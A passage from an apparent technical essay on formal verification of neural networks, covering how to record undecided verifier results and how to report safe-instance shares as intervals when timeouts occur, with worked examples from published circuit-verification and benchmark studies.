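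A query contains a version number, the declarations of the networks, and the assertions about their inputs and outputs. Users can write a threshold τ into an assertion, such as f ≤ τ, but the query has no field for the tolerance ε, which is a setting of the verifier. The query either has a solution or doesn't, whatever the tolerance. "Undecided" describes what one run established, so the details have to come from that run's output.

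### What to record for one undecided instance

The tanh example with the limit c = 1.53 gave a tolerance-limited result. A useful record of that run could look like this, assuming that it used 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding:

| Item | Entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound L | −0.0014 | The network exceeds its limit by at most 0.0014 |
| Upper bound U | 0.0132 | The smallest margin is at most 0.0132 |
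| Input x̂ that gives U | −0.05 | Anyone with the network can check U |
| Tolerance ε | 0.02 | A rerun needs a smaller tolerance than this |
| Unit of the margin | same unit as the output; limit 1.53 | Any excess is below 0.1% of the limit |
| Reason for stopping | tolerance reached | More time won't help unless ε is smaller |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit, outward rounding | L is valid for f, but the deployed network still needs an allowance η |

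With both bounds, readers can apply thresholds other than the original user's without running the verifier again. An engineer who can accept an excess of 0.005 may approve this system, because L is above −0.005. Another who needs a reserve of 0.015 must reject it, because U is below 0.015. If the record gave only the verdict and ε, neither could decide, because they would know only that m* lies between −0.02 and 0.02. E-Globe already returns both bounds.

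For a classifier, the entry on the unit should also include how large the scores usually are or how quickly they change with the input.

The program should store x̂ with all its digits. Suppose X has an upper bound of 0.123456789 in one coordinate and x̂ lies on that bound. Rounding to six decimal places changes the coordinate to 0.123457, which is outside X, and under the 2026 rules that alone would make a counterexample invalid. Storing all digits is also sensible for inputs that only come close to a violation, since readers may want to start a new search from them.

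For a budget-limited result, the record should include the time and memory limits and the hardware. Earlier values of L also help. If L rose from −4 to −0.1 during the last minute, a longer run looks promising. If L has stayed at −4 for an hour, a tighter relaxation would probably help more than extra time. A crash, an unsupported operation or a loss of numerical precision needs its own label, because extra time won't fix it.

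The entry on arithmetic should name any external solver. Brix and colleagues report that in 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found false proofs by Marabou on a set of image networks. Marabou had passed the problems to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where the organisers expected counterexamples. Anyone who had recorded which solver produced each bound could identify the affected results and rerun them.

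### Totals over many instances

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 instances, proves 820 safe, refutes 120 and leaves 60 undecided. The safe share is 82% if all 60 are unsafe and 88% if all 60 are safe. If the proofs and counterexamples are sound, the true share lies within this range.

Some authors drop the undecided instances, which here gives 820/940, or 87.2%. The true share could be as low as 82%, so this figure isn't a lower bound. It is a good estimate only if undecided instances are safe about as often as decided ones, and there is little reason to expect that. Undecided instances may have margins close to zero, which could make failures more common among them. But attacks often find failures within seconds, as in VeriNet's experiments, so the instances that remain could be mostly safe.

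The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second network has 850 proofs, 140 counterexamples and 10 undecided instances:

| Network | Undecided count as unsafe | Undecided excluded | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0% | 87.2% | 82.0–88.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 85.9% | 85.0–86.0% |

Network B looks safer if undecided instances count as unsafe, and network A looks safer if they are left out. The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is safer.

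The range applies only to the 1,000 tested instances. If they are a random sample from a larger set, sampling error widens the range for that set to roughly 80–90%.

Counting each kind of undecided result separately lets readers conclude more. If 45 of the 60 undecided instances are tolerance-limited with ε = 0.01, then m* is above −0.01 in at least 865 instances, so at least 86.5% of the instances meet the specification or miss it by less than 0.01. The other 15 undecided instances could fail by any amount.

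### When researchers leave out timeouts

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations in the rest of the network with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays close to that of the full network.

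A circuit can pass a test with one set of replacement values and fail with slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues therefore used α,β-CROWN to check whether each circuit stayed close to the full network for every set of replacement values that a small region of inputs could produce. They compared circuits found using zeros or averages with circuits that the verifier had certified during the search. Each check had a time limit of 45 seconds, or 120 seconds for the finished circuits on CIFAR-10.

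They left out every batch of images for which the check of the zero-based or average-based circuit timed out, and gave fairness as the reason. Counting a timeout as a failure would lower the scores of the competing methods because of the verifier's limits, which would favour their own. They also published the timeout rates. With these and the numbers of batches, a reader can work out what the percentages would be if all the omitted circuits failed or all of them passed:

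| Dataset | Batches left out | Zeros: published share | Zeros: possible range | Averages: published share | Averages: possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31 of 100 | 46.4% | 32–63% | 33.3% | 23–54% |
| MNIST | 12 of 100 | 58.0% | 51–63% | 55.7% | 49–61% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 8 of 129 | 38.0% | 36–42% | 40.5% | 38–44% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 of 100 | 57.1% | 56–58% | 63.3% | 62–64% |

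These ranges are the widest possible because a batch counts as missing if either check timed out, even though the verifier may have decided the other one.

The main conclusion of Hadad and colleagues holds even if every omitted circuit passes, because all their certified circuits passed and the other methods would reach at most 64%. On CIFAR-10, the ranges overlap too much to support the claim that zeros produce more robust circuits than averages, as the published figures suggest. On TaxiNet, averages produce more robust circuits than zeros whatever the omitted checks would have shown.

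A related experiment varied the network's input instead of the replacement values, and only 1% to 5% of the checks timed out. The effect was largest on TaxiNet, where including the timeouts turns the published share of 9.5% into a range of 9% to 14%. Leaving out even a few per cent of the cases can therefore matter when the reported share is small.

The same paper treats timeouts differently during the search for certified circuits. The algorithm removes a component only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit, so the component stays after a timeout. This preserves the final circuit's robustness guarantee. But the paper also claims that the circuits are minimal in various senses, which requires showing that removing certain components would break them. A timeout doesn't show this, so an unnecessary component may remain.

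### Four policies

The next table applies four common options to the example with 820 proofs, 120 counterexamples and 60 undecided instances.

| Policy | Result | Claim it supports | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as unsafe | 82% | At least 82% are safe | Certified accuracy of image classifiers |
| Exclude | 87.2% | 87.2% of the decided instances are safe | Hadad and colleagues, when comparing circuits |
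| Report the interval | 82–88% | The safe share lies in this range | E-Globe, for the margin of a single instance |
| Rerun with a smaller ε | a range at most as wide | The safe share lies in the new range | Gao and colleagues' advice for theorem proving |

Counting undecided instances as unsafe suits someone who has to approve a system, because the share reported as safe can't be too high. Gao and colleagues recommend the same treatment for δ-sat answers. But the remaining 18% don't necessarily fail, and counting them as unsafe can mislead readers who compare networks.

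Certified accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, follows this policy. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen checked six image classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. The true share could be from 66.04% to 72.62% for the first network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, and its certified accuracy lower only because it is harder to verify.

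Researchers can reasonably exclude undecided instances when their claim concerns only the decided ones, for example when they compare how quickly two verifiers finish problems that both can solve. Results that leave out undecided instances don't support a claim about the whole set. The excluded share also depends on the time limit, so percentages from papers with different limits aren't directly comparable.

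The interval gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of instances that satisfy the property, without assuming anything about the undecided ones. Readers can calculate it from the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and undecided instances, so a paper can easily include these counts even if its headline figure is different. However, a wide interval may not be enough to make a decision.

In that case, rerunning with a smaller ε can help with tolerance-limited instances, and more time or a better method can help with budget-limited ones. α,β-CROWN has no ε to reduce, and giving it more time can take a lot of computing. Kaulen's 2,994 timeouts took about 832 hours, and doubling the time limit could add another 832, or twice that if the verifier has to start from scratch.

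When verdicts are sound, users can rerun undecided instances as often as they like and stop at any time, because a proof or counterexample from any run remains valid. But each rerun could produce a false proof if the arithmetic is unsound, and users most often rerun the instances with margins closest to zero, where small errors matter most. Users should therefore tighten the arithmetic together with ε, and report any instances that remain undecided as an interval.
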